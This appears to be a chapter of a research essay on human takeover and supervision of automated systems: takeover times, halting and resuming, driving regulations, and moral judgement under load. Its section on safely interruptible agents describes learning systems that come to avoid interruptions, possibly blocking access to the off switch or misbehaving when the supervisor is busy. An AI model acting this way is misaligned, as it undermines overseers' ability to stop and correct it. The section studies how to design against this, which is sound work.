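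### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this before anyone ran these experiments. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where a human operator takes over in abnormal conditions. Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are the difficult parts of the job, and they become harder without the easy parts, which kept the operator practised and informed.

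Physical skills decay without use, so an expert operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Novices overshoot and correct when they move a process to a new level, while experienced operators do it smoothly. Yet operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

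According to Bainbridge, operators' knowledge of the current state consists of the results of their earlier predictions and decisions about the process, rather than a set of readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over and must act at once has only a minimum of information to go on.

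A drone supervisor who takes over when the third drone starts to descend is in the same position. They may not know that the drone filmed the same teenager an hour ago, and that fact could settle whether to film again.

It is also ironic that a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, and then asks a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that, since the person can't repeat the calculation in time, they can only judge at a higher level whether the results are acceptable. This is a poor substitute for checking in a plant, but it is more suited to moral supervision, where the supervisor's job is to judge whether an action is acceptable. However, Bainbridge's main remedy for inattention was an alarm for every rare event that somebody must notice quickly, and the "human moral decision maker" pattern has no alarm for moral decisions.

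### The time condition

A takeover succeeds only if the supervisor finishes in time. The time budget runs from the first sign of a decision to the moment when nobody can change it any more. Within it, the supervisor must notice the sign, understand the situation and decide what to do, and the system must halt or change course:

*time budget > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to halt*

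Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second and picks out a man 300 metres ahead. Its display immediately shows that the drone is set to profile him, and it will start filming when it reaches him. The time budget is 300 ÷ 10 = 30 seconds. The times in the table are illustrative, not measured.

| Step | Supervisor following this drone | Supervisor busy with another drone |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 s | 14 s |
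| Understand | 10 s | 12 s |
| Decide | 8 s | 8 s |
| Halt | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total | 25 s | 37 s |
| Margin | 5 s to spare | 7 s too late |

The busy supervisor is too late, although they understand and decide almost as fast as the other supervisor. The drone could give them enough time by showing its intention at 375 metres, or by flying at 8 metres per second, which would extend the time available to 37.5 seconds. At 15 metres per second there would be 20 seconds, and both supervisors would be too late.

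Being out of the loop mostly lengthens the time a supervisor needs to notice and understand what is happening. Good projection can lengthen the time budget. For example, a supervisor who sees that the search is heading towards a clinic can start thinking about patients' privacy before the drone has picked anybody out.

If the system can halt and wait without causing harm, the supervisor can also halt it on suspicion and deliberate afterwards. With five seconds for a quick look, the busy supervisor needs 14 + 5 + 3 = 22 seconds and halts the system in time.

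### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover come from automated cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

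Much of this spread reflects how much time drivers had. The highest average comes from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers didn't have to hurry. Across the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues distinguish what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. A short one can be a sign of danger, because some studies found that drivers with little time responded fast but braked or steered violently.

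Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which is better evidence of cause and effect:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
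| Surrounding traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Request to take over, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for sound, vibration, closed eyes and traffic come from five or fewer studies each. A statistical model that used all 520 averages and adjusted for other differences between studies gave smaller effects. In its baseline case, an urgent takeover with an audible request, drivers needed 2.15 seconds. Holding a device raised this to 2.71 seconds, and removing the sound raised it to 2.66. Both probably do slow takeovers, but the delay may be closer to half a second than to a second and a half. Age made no consistent difference.

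*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that a task delays takeover if it occupies the driver's eyes and mind, and delays it more if it also occupies the hands. A supervisor who is steering one drone by hand when another needs attention has all three occupied.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should allow. The experiments they cover recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven is a common choice, although one of the experiments behind it found that drivers had poor situation awareness with that budget. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a buffer:

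*time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer*

In the studies usable for the calculation, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time budgets left a further 6 seconds. However, Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which results improve as the budget grows beyond the time the driver needs and then get worse. If a request comes far too early, the driver may see nothing wrong, take the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

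A drone could likewise slow down whenever its supervisor is busy elsewhere. The prediction would be less certain because it would have to account for moral deliberation as well as a hand movement.

### Why the average is the wrong number

In an invented example, two supervisors each have 30 seconds to take over a decision. The first always takes 28 seconds. The second takes 20 seconds nine times in ten and 60 seconds otherwise. The second supervisor's average is lower, at (9 × 20 + 60) ÷ 10 = 24 seconds, but that supervisor is late for a tenth of the decisions, while the first is never late. Measured takeover times are skewed in the same direction, with most short and a few very long.

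In one experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed response times, about 5 per cent would exceed 7 seconds. On the same assumption, a designer who allowed 4 seconds because the average was lower would leave about a third of these drivers without enough time.

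The averages are also too low because they leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues note that these participants had no takeover time to report. The average is still useful because it correlates closely with the spread (0.82 across the studies), so conditions that slow drivers down on average tend to produce more very slow ones too. But a crash may depend on something far rarer, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't be used to set a safe time budget.

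Supervisors are likely to respond most slowly to the hardest moral decisions. A supervisor will quickly stop a drone from filming through a bedroom window but take much longer to decide about the man outside the clinic. If the time allowed for a takeover were based on the average response, it would be too short for the decisions that need the most thought.

### Control returns before understanding

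A driver who has touched the brake has taken over by Zhang and colleagues' measure, but may not know what is in the next lane. Lu and colleagues studied how long drivers need to learn this. They showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane motorway, seen from the middle lane, with four or six other cars. Each person watched 24 videos lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each video, they placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going slower than their own car, faster, or at the same speed.

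Participants got better at counting the cars as viewing time increased to about 7 seconds, and at placing them as it increased to about 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the length of the longest video. This order makes sense because people have to find a car before they can watch how it moves. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, as participants looked at the mirrors often at first and less often later.

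Together with results that Lu and colleagues cite from other experiments, this gives a rough order in which drivers recover:

| What the driver has recovered | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 s |
| Hands are on the wheel | 1.5 s |
| First look in the mirrors | 3 s |
| Number of nearby cars | 7 s |
| Positions of nearby cars | 7 to 12 s |
| Relative speeds of nearby cars | 20 s or more |
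| Fully stable control of the car | up to 20 or 40 s |

The times in the table come from different experiments, so they don't describe any one driver. But they show that a driver can have their hands on the wheel long before they know which cars are closing in. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* studied hazards that had not yet appeared, comparing warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds with continuous manual driving. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving manually throughout.

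Lu and colleagues found no significant link between how well participants reproduced the traffic and whether they said they had too little time or that the task was hard. If this holds for supervisors, it would be unwise to let them decide for themselves when they are ready to take over.

The times are probably underestimates. The participants were young people at a technical university who had no other task, the cars never changed lane or speed, and everybody knew that a question was coming. The experiment also mostly tested perception. Judging relative speed involves some projection, since it lets a person work out where the cars will be. Comprehension, the level at which a supervisor realises that a figure on the screen is a patient, was hardly involved, because nobody had to say which cars mattered.

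### From cars to moral decisions

Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected from driving experiments, 486 measured responses to a takeover request from the car, and the other 34 measured responses to a critical event in the environment. A drone's supervisor gets no such request, and a man walking past a clinic is harder to notice than a crashed car in the lane ahead. So the experiments measure very little of the time a supervisor needs to notice a problem. In the worked example, that time determined whether the takeover succeeded.

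They also exclude most of the time needed to decide. A driver may have to choose between braking and steering, but does not have to judge whether a crash would be bad. The supervisor has to weigh the man's privacy against the chance of catching a thief, and haste may affect the quality of that judgement. Two or three seconds is therefore a minimum for regaining control and gives almost no indication of how long a person needs to make a moral decision. The 7 to 20 seconds from Lu and colleagues come closer, but they cover only the time needed to understand a simple scene.

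The directions of the effects are more likely to carry over than their sizes. Zhang and colleagues say the same about the step from simulators to real roads, where the sizes do seem to change. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, less than half the average from the simulator studies. Supervisors, too, will probably respond faster with free hands, some recent practice, and signals they can hear or feel. Practice is the hardest of these to provide, because weeks might pass between a supervisor's first morally sensitive decision and the next. Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover, but it usually came within the same experiment.

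How much time a takeover needs, and how much is available, depends on the system. A driver has to understand only the vehicle they are sitting in, while a drone supervisor may first have to find the right drone on the screen and then learn where it is and what it has been doing. A surgeon who has followed a robot's operation from the start already knows the patient and may need little time to understand the situation, but a bleeding vessel may leave no time to decide. The developer who supervises a model for predicting diabetes has weeks to understand a bias and decide what to do about it. The only long delay is in noticing the bias, which can take years if nobody compares the model's accuracy between groups of patients.

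## How the system halts and resumes

The "human moral decision maker" pattern requires a machine that can halt and resume its work at any time. Van der Waa and colleagues describe this requirement in one line, but halting and resuming involve about eight steps, and a takeover can fail at any of them. In the table, the supervisor stops the drone that is about to film the man in the grey jacket outside the clinic.

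| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | The supervisor stops the drone | The radio link drops, or the supervisor stops the wrong drone |
| Move to a safe state | The drone climbs and circles | It climbs into another drone's path |
| Save the state of the work | It records whom it was following and why | It keeps the route but loses the list of people it has already ruled out |
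| Hand over | It sends the supervisor the video and the reason for the match | The picture does not show the clinic's sign |
| Human decision | The supervisor decides whether to film | The decision takes longer than the drone can wait |
| Check the world | The drone looks for the man again | He has gone inside, and another man in a grey jacket is standing there |
| Authorise | The supervisor approves the filming | The approval is for "track 14", a label that now belongs to the other man |
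| Resume | The drone carries on as the supervisor decided | After a refusal, it picks out the same man on its next pass |

Designers can easily forget to check whether the situation has changed, because a saved state doesn't show that it is out of date. A man who walks at 1.4 metres per second covers 56 metres while a supervisor deliberates for 40 seconds, and a child may have joined him. The supervisor could attach conditions to the approval, such as "film him within 20 seconds, if he is still alone". If a condition fails, the drone sends a new request. Each request takes time, so the conditions should cover only facts that would have changed the decision.

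A refusal needs as much care as an approval. The man still matches the description, so the drone will select him again unless the refusal becomes part of its instructions. The supervisor also has to say whether the refusal covers only this man or everybody outside the clinic, and when it ends.

### Tasks without a neutral pause

A pause is neutral if nothing gets worse while it lasts. Few physical tasks allow one.

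A drone in flight uses up its battery while it waits. If it has six minutes of power left and the flight home takes four, the supervisor has two minutes to decide. If the supervisor stopped the drone to protect people's privacy, its camera may also keep recording them during the wait. Turning the camera away would prevent this, but the supervisor would then have no new pictures to base the decision on.

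In surgery, how long a robot can acceptably pause depends on what it is doing. Van der Waa and colleagues contrast disinfecting a wound, which can wait, with stopping a bleed, which is urgent. If a patient is losing 200 millilitres of blood a minute and the robot freezes, the patient loses 300 millilitres during a decision that takes 90 seconds. Pressing on the vessel would be a better safe state, but it takes skill, and the robot would have to do it without help. Even then, the patient stays under anaesthetic with an open wound.

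A car that halts in the middle of a junction blocks crossing traffic, which may include an ambulance, so it should stop before the junction or drive through and stop on the far side. Neither works if many cars stop near the same junctions, as Waymo's driverless taxis did during a power cut in San Francisco in 2025.

Moving to a safe state can injure someone. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor side impact.

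Most systems therefore can't be expected to halt "at any time". A designer can more realistically specify the points at which the system can halt, how it reaches the nearest one, and how long it can wait there. This adds a second deadline to the time condition, because the supervisor must stop the system within the time budget and then decide before the safe state becomes unsafe.

### The people harmed by a pause

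Halting is less cautious than it looks, because a machine that seems to do nothing can still allow harm. While the drone circles, the thief may get away and rob somebody else, and the patient in the blocked ambulance may die.

Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Philippa Foot defended this view with two cases. In one, rescuers hurry to save five people from the tide and leave another person to die elsewhere. In the other, they can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road. Foot thought the rescuers may leave the one person to die but may not drive over the trapped man, though one person dies either way. This supports halting as the drone's default, because filming an innocent man is a harm the drone would do, while the next robbery is a harm it would allow.

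But halting does not always count as allowing harm. Jeff McMahan compares a boy who plugs a leaking dike with his finger and later pulls it out with a worker who seals a leaking pipe and removes the seal a year later. McMahan thinks the boy lets people die, because his help still depended on his continuing effort, while the worker kills. A surgical robot that stops pressing on a blood vessel resembles the boy, and one that removes a clip it fitted an hour ago resembles the worker. But if the robot made the cut, the bleeding is harm it did, whether or not it then stops. A car that stops on a motorway also does something, because it puts an obstacle in front of the next driver.

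James Rachels denied that the distinction matters in itself. In his example, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another plans to do the same but finds the child already drowning and watches. Rachels thought the two equally bad. A designer who agrees with him should simply compare the expected harms, and halt when

*p × C > r × t*

where *p* is the probability that the supervisor would reject the planned action, *C* is the harm that the action would do, *r* is the harm that each second of waiting causes, and *t* is the length of the pause. Suppose that *p* is 0.1, *C* is 60 units of harm and *r* is 0.5 units. Halting is then better if the pause lasts less than 12 seconds. A designer who sides with Foot might count harm done three times as heavily as harm allowed, which raises the limit to 36 seconds. If waiting is ten times as harmful, as it might be during a bleed, the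 limits fall to 1.2 and 3.6 seconds. So the dispute matters for a drone, but in an emergency both designers would reject a long pause.

It is also unclear whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm helps designers. The designer chooses the default months in advance, for thousands of pauses, and can estimate who will suffer from each option. Writing "hover and wait" into a program is an act, and it removes the excuse that nobody made a choice, but it does not turn allowing harm into doing harm. Similarly, a hospital that writes a policy of not resuscitating certain patients still allows their deaths rather than causing them.

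### When a driver does not answer

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates within its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour while the driver does something else. If the car needs the driver to take over again, it issues a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car defaults to a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means it stops in the least dangerous place it can reach.

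| Time after the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keeps driving, and shuts down films or games on its own displays |
| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the manoeuvre and its hazard lights |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill, if it was travelling at 130 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s² |

The regulation sets 4 m/s² as the normal upper limit for braking. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 while braking at that limit, 524 metres in all. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough to stop the car before it gets there, and for an unexpected one, such as roadworks, as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre at once.

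Ten seconds is ample time to take hold of the wheel, but Lu and colleagues' experiment suggests it is barely enough to learn where the other cars are. The regulation partly allows for this by requiring the car to keep control, after a driver responds to the demand by taking hold of the wheel, until it has confirmed that the driver is attentive. The car can do this by checking, for example, that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, although a driver can look at the road without understanding the traffic.

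Under the United Nations rules for resuming, the system switches itself off after the manoeuvre, the car may not move off until somebody drives it, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine is restarted. These rules prevent a car from resuming on out-of-date information, but they require a driver. The regulation also avoids the problem of junctions by allowing the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have no crossing traffic.

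Where the car stops also matters. The regulation lets it stop on the hard shoulder or, if it can't get there, in its own lane. According to the British Standards Institution's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), the January definition of the end state required a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", while the June definition requires a "stable, stopped condition" that the car enters to reduce the risk of a crash. A car stopped in the fast lane fits the June definition much more easily than the January one.

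The ten-second rule still stands. The later supplements that GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises cover other matters, such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference. But more general rules are on the way. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved a regulation for cars that do all the driving. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, so this regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a proposal that GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes, lane-keeping systems approved under No. 185 would no longer be subject to No. 157 or its ten-second rule.

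Regulators are discussing gaps in the new text. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists papers from October in which Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road safety group ask for a provision requiring the car to fall back to a safe condition if the user is not properly engaged when the transition time runs out. Britain points out that the text does not cover reactivation after a fault has cleared. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE, an engineering standards body, noted in April that manufacturers need not report a car that reaches its safe condition in an unsafe place. Without such reports, regulators will find it hard to learn how often these stops endanger people.

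### How people return to an interrupted task

A takeover also interrupts the supervisor. While they decide about one drone, they stop watching the other three, and they need time to get back to monitoring them afterwards. Psychologists call this delay the resumption lag and measure it from the end of the interruption to the person's first action on the original task.

*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, by Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, reports three experiments in which the lag before people resumed a task grew when interruptions were longer or more demanding. The interruptions lasted up to a minute, and the results fit a theory that the memory of a suspended goal fades unless the person rehearses it. A hard moral decision is long and demanding, and it leaves little chance to rehearse. So a supervisor who deliberates carefully about the man outside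 the clinic is likely to be slower to notice what the other drones are doing.

Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people who were solving simple puzzles. People resumed faster if they had a brief chance to prepare before the break, and more slowly if the experimenters changed the visual cues afterwards. A drone supervisor's screen always changes during a takeover, because the other drones keep moving. The display could help by marking which drones have changed task in the meantime. The supervisor could also glance at the other drones before taking over, if the time budget allows.

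The lag is harder to measure for supervisors than for people solving puzzles because supervisors mostly watch and take few actions. A supervisor may also click on a drone at once, before working out what it is doing.

The handover has to make up for what the supervisor missed or forgot. According to van der Waa and colleagues, it should cover the progress of the task, present threats and opportunities, and the relevant context, including any information that is missing. For a surgeon who takes over from a robot during a bleed, a good handover would contain:

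- the decision to make, and how long the robot can safely hold the vessel closed
- what the robot has done so far, and what it was about to do
- what the patient decided beforehand about risks and quality of life
- what may soon get worse, such as a second vessel that is close to tearing
- what the robot could not see or measure
- what the robot will do if the surgeon doesn't answer

The deadline and the default should come first, because the surgeon may have no time for the rest. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that a handover can take so long that the decision comes too late. The choice and wording of the facts can also bias the decision.

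The supervisor then has to hand the work back. If a surgeon closes the vessel in an unusual place, the robot needs that information before it continues, or it may follow a plan that no longer fits the patient.

### Machines that learn from being stopped

Some systems keep learning while they work. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and becomes more likely to take those that bring more reward. An interruption usually reduces its reward, so it may learn to avoid whatever led to the interruption.

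Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns 10 points and sorting earns 6. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. These interruptions cut the average for fetching to 5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the owner only wanted to keep it dry. A more capable system might learn to stop people from reaching the switch.

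An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it learns in this way. *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (Armstrong, 2016) expresses this as a requirement that the agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) converge to the one that would be best if there were no more interruptions.

Whether a system meets this condition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, they adjust the estimate towards a target:

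*Q-learning: target = reward + γ × value of the best next action*

*Sarsa: target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken*

The factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose *γ* is 0.9, and a drone that learns this way can fly to the market or the harbour. The flight itself brings no reward. At the market, searching is worth 10 and returning to base is worth 2, but half the time the supervisor interrupts and sends the drone back to base. At the harbour, searching is worth 7 and nobody interrupts.

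| Method | Value of flying to the market | Value of flying to the harbour | What the drone learns to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 | The market |
| Sarsa | 0.9 × (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5.4 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 | The harbour |

Q-learning ignores the forced return because its target uses the best next action, whatever the drone does. Sarsa's target includes the forced return, so the drone learns to go where the supervisor leaves it alone. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change. The changed version calculates its target from the action the system would have chosen without the interruption. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes the general idea as updating the system as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

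A drone that learned from this discarded information would learn where interruptions happen, but nothing about patients' privacy. If the supervisor kept stopping it outside the clinic, it might learn to avoid the clinic, which would look like an improvement. It could just as well learn to film people when the supervisor is busy. Designers who want a drone to respect patients should put that into its instructions or rewards.

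*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the proof for Q-learning also requires the system to obey an interruption only with a certain probability, which rises towards 1 over time. Otherwise, constant interruptions could keep the system from gaining the experience it needs. At a probability of 0.9, a drone ignores one stop signal in ten. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not for a drone flying over a clinic or a device inside a patient's skull. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes avoiding this problem by switching the system's sensors and controls to a simulation when somebody presses the button. The system goes on earning reward in the simulation while people take charge of the real machine.

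None of this affects a system that stops learning before anyone uses it. But if developers later train a new version on records of its work, the interruptions in those records could cause the same distortion.

### Pausing AI agents

Unlike drones and surgical robots, AI agents built on language models seem to be able to pause neutrally. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software in which such agents do the main work and the program pauses at checkpoints to get a person's permission or a clarification. Before an agent sends an email, for example, the software can hold the message, save the agent's plan and wait. Separate software enforces the rules, so the pause does not depend on the agent stopping itself.

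A paused agent has no battery to run down, so it can wait all weekend. In the meantime, though, a customer may cancel the order that the email is about, or another agent may edit the same file, so the software has to check for changes before it resumes. The person who approves the email also needs a proper handover. Luo and Leon-Garcia mention a coding agent that ran for 25 hours, and someone approving a step in the twentieth hour will remember little of the first hour.

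Pausing an agent prevents further actions but does not undo completed ones. The recipient of a message may have already read and forwarded it, and a deleted file can be recovered only if a copy exists. Stopping partway through a task can also be worse than either finishing it or never starting. If a manager stops an agent that has sent 30 of 100 redundancy notices, 30 people know they have lost their jobs and the other 70 hear rumours.

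If an action is irreversible, the checkpoint has to come before it, or the designer has to make the action reversible for a while. Software can move deleted files to a bin and empty it after a month. Gmail's "undo send" delays sending an email for up to 30 seconds so that the user can cancel it. Either method helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. A program that asks for permission to delete files but not to send emails will let an agent send the whole office a routine update that reveals why a colleague is in hospital.

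## What cognitive load and haste do to moral judgement

A supervisor who halts the drone in time still has to decide what to do about the man outside the clinic, perhaps with 20 seconds left and three other drones moving on the screen. Such work demands attention and working memory, and psychologists call this demand cognitive load. Human takeover is worthwhile only if people still judge well under this load and in a hurry.

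Most experiments on this question test one theory, the dual-process account of moral judgement. Its best-known examples involve a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workmen. In one version, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the stranger, although either act would kill one person and save five.

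Psychologists call the answer that saves the most lives utilitarian, because it aims at the best consequences. They call the refusal to kill deontological, because it fits a morality of rights and duties. In the psychologist Joshua Greene's account, automatic emotional responses drive typical deontological judgements, and controlled reasoning drives typical utilitarian ones. The thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong emotional response that reasoning rarely overrides, while that of throwing a switch sets off little or none.

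Controlled reasoning needs time and attention, so the account predicts that busy or hurried people will give fewer utilitarian answers. For the drone's supervisor, the utilitarian answer might be to film the man because the thief could rob somebody else, and the deontological answer might be to leave him alone because he has a right to privacy. An overloaded supervisor would then film fewer people than a rested one. The number of drones on a screen is no reason for or against filming anybody, even if filming fewer people might be the better policy. The tracking condition of meaningful human control requires a supervisor to respond to moral reasons, and one whose answers depended on the number of drones would not be doing so.

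### Slower answers, but the same answers

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, tested the prediction on 82 people. They used hard dilemmas, such as whether to smother your own crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing a group of people, including the baby. The text appeared on a screen letter by letter. In the load condition, digits streamed beneath it, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw a 5.

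When people had to look for digits while making moral judgements, this cognitive load slowed their utilitarian answers by about 0.75 seconds but did not slow their deontological ones. They gave as many utilitarian answers as they did without the load. Greene and colleagues suggested that people had been determined to push through it. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* objects that this makes sense only if they knew beforehand which answer they wanted to reach. The article also points out that looking for digits might slow utilitarian answers by interfering with counting lives, rather than with moral reasoning in general. A delay of 0.75 seconds would matter little to a supervisor who had 30 seconds to decide.

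Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, found that haste changed people's answers to some moral dilemmas. They gave ten dilemmas to 67 psychology students, who had either at most 8 seconds to answer or a compulsory three minutes to think. In three of the dilemmas, somebody uses physical force on an innocent person to save others, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Hurried students gave the deontological answer to these three 52 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for students who had three minutes. Haste made no significant difference to answers on the other seven. In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig set no time limits but asked 40 students to answer quickly and intuitively and another 40 to take as long as they liked. The figures were almost the same, at 50 and 32 per cent.

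These results fit the dual-process account well, but they come from three dilemmas and fewer than 150 students. Suter and Hertwig also distracted another 34 students for three minutes and then asked for an intuitive answer. These students gave the deontological answer 31 per cent of the time, the same rate as those who had spent the three minutes thinking, which complicates the earlier results. Perhaps people go on weighing a dilemma without noticing, as Suter and Hertwig suggest, or perhaps the first emotional response fades.

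### Larger studies

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran a much larger test, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to respond to each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before responding. The dilemmas were the two trolley cases, a lifeboat case, and a case in which a hospital watchman can divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one.

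| Dilemma | Utilitarian answers within 35 s | Utilitarian answers after 35 s |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley and switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Hospital fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average of all four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

Haste did not significantly change the average share of utilitarian answers. But it significantly increased them in the footbridge case, where the dual-process account most clearly predicts a fall. Tinghög and colleagues also tested the effect of load on 311 Swedish students. They put 143 of them under load, in most cases by having them remember seven-digit numbers while they answered, and the other 168 were controls. The loaded students gave slightly fewer utilitarian answers, 46.0 against 50.7 per cent, but this difference was not significant either.

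Tinghög and colleagues' 35-second limit may not have hurried people very much. Suter and Hertwig's students took about 27 seconds to read a dilemma before their 8 seconds began, so the two limits may have been similar in practice, but a fast reader would have had plenty of the 35 seconds left. To check that their method worked, Tinghög and colleagues gave other people a puzzle with a 7-second limit. Hurried people did worse at it, but that doesn't show that 35 seconds is short for a dilemma.

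Other researchers have questioned the idea that a deontological impulse comes first and reasoning then corrects it. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes an experiment by Bago and De Neys in which people gave the first answer that came to mind and then reconsidered. About 74 per cent of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times, and about 11 per cent changed from deontological to utilitarian. So most people who ended with the utilitarian answer had started with it. *Challenges for the sequential two-system model of moral judgement* (Gürçay and Baron, 2017) concludes that both answers are usually available from the start and compete.

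The link to emotion is uncertain too. If an unpleasant feeling stops people from smothering the baby, exposing them to something pleasant first should make them more willing to do it. Cummins and Cummins report the opposite in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012). In the control group, 18 of 45 people gave the utilitarian answer, compared with only 9 of 45 who had just rated pleasant stimuli.

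*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies put people under cognitive load or time pressure, some involved people who were tired or stressed, and others encouraged people to reflect or to trust their intuition. Rehren measured the effect as *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with positive values for effects in the direction the dual-process account predicts. The pooled effect was 0.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12, and narrowly missed significance. If half of an unhurried group gave the utilitarian answer, an effect of this size would mean a drop of two or three percentage points in a hurried group, compared with the 21-point gap in Suter and Hertwig's first experiment.

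Even the estimate of 0.06 is probably too high, because small studies that contradicted the account seem to have gone unpublished. A standard correction for this lowers the estimate to −0.02. Greene and colleagues consider hard personal dilemmas the right test, but studies that used only those dilemmas gave a non-significant estimate of 0.05.

The dual-process account therefore gives no good reason to expect load to push supervisors towards one kind of answer. Load may still matter in some cases, even though the average effect was near zero. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and nearly half of the studies reported no check that their method had affected people's thinking. The studies with a successful check had a pooled effect of 0.11, which was statistically significant but small.

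Haste may have more influence on other moral judgements. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, a preregistered experiment with 1,500 people, those under time pressure more often preferred an equal division of money to an efficient one. Time pressure did not affect whether they gave money away or how they viewed transactions that many people find repugnant. Haste might be a greater problem for a supervisor who allocates scarce hospital beds than for one who supervises a drone.

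### What an unchanged average can hide

Cognitive load might make individual answers less consistent without changing the average. Suppose 50 of 100 supervisors would film the man outside the clinic, and load makes a fifth of each group change their minds. Ten switch to not filming and ten switch to filming, so the total is still 50, but 20 supervisors have changed their decision for no moral reason.

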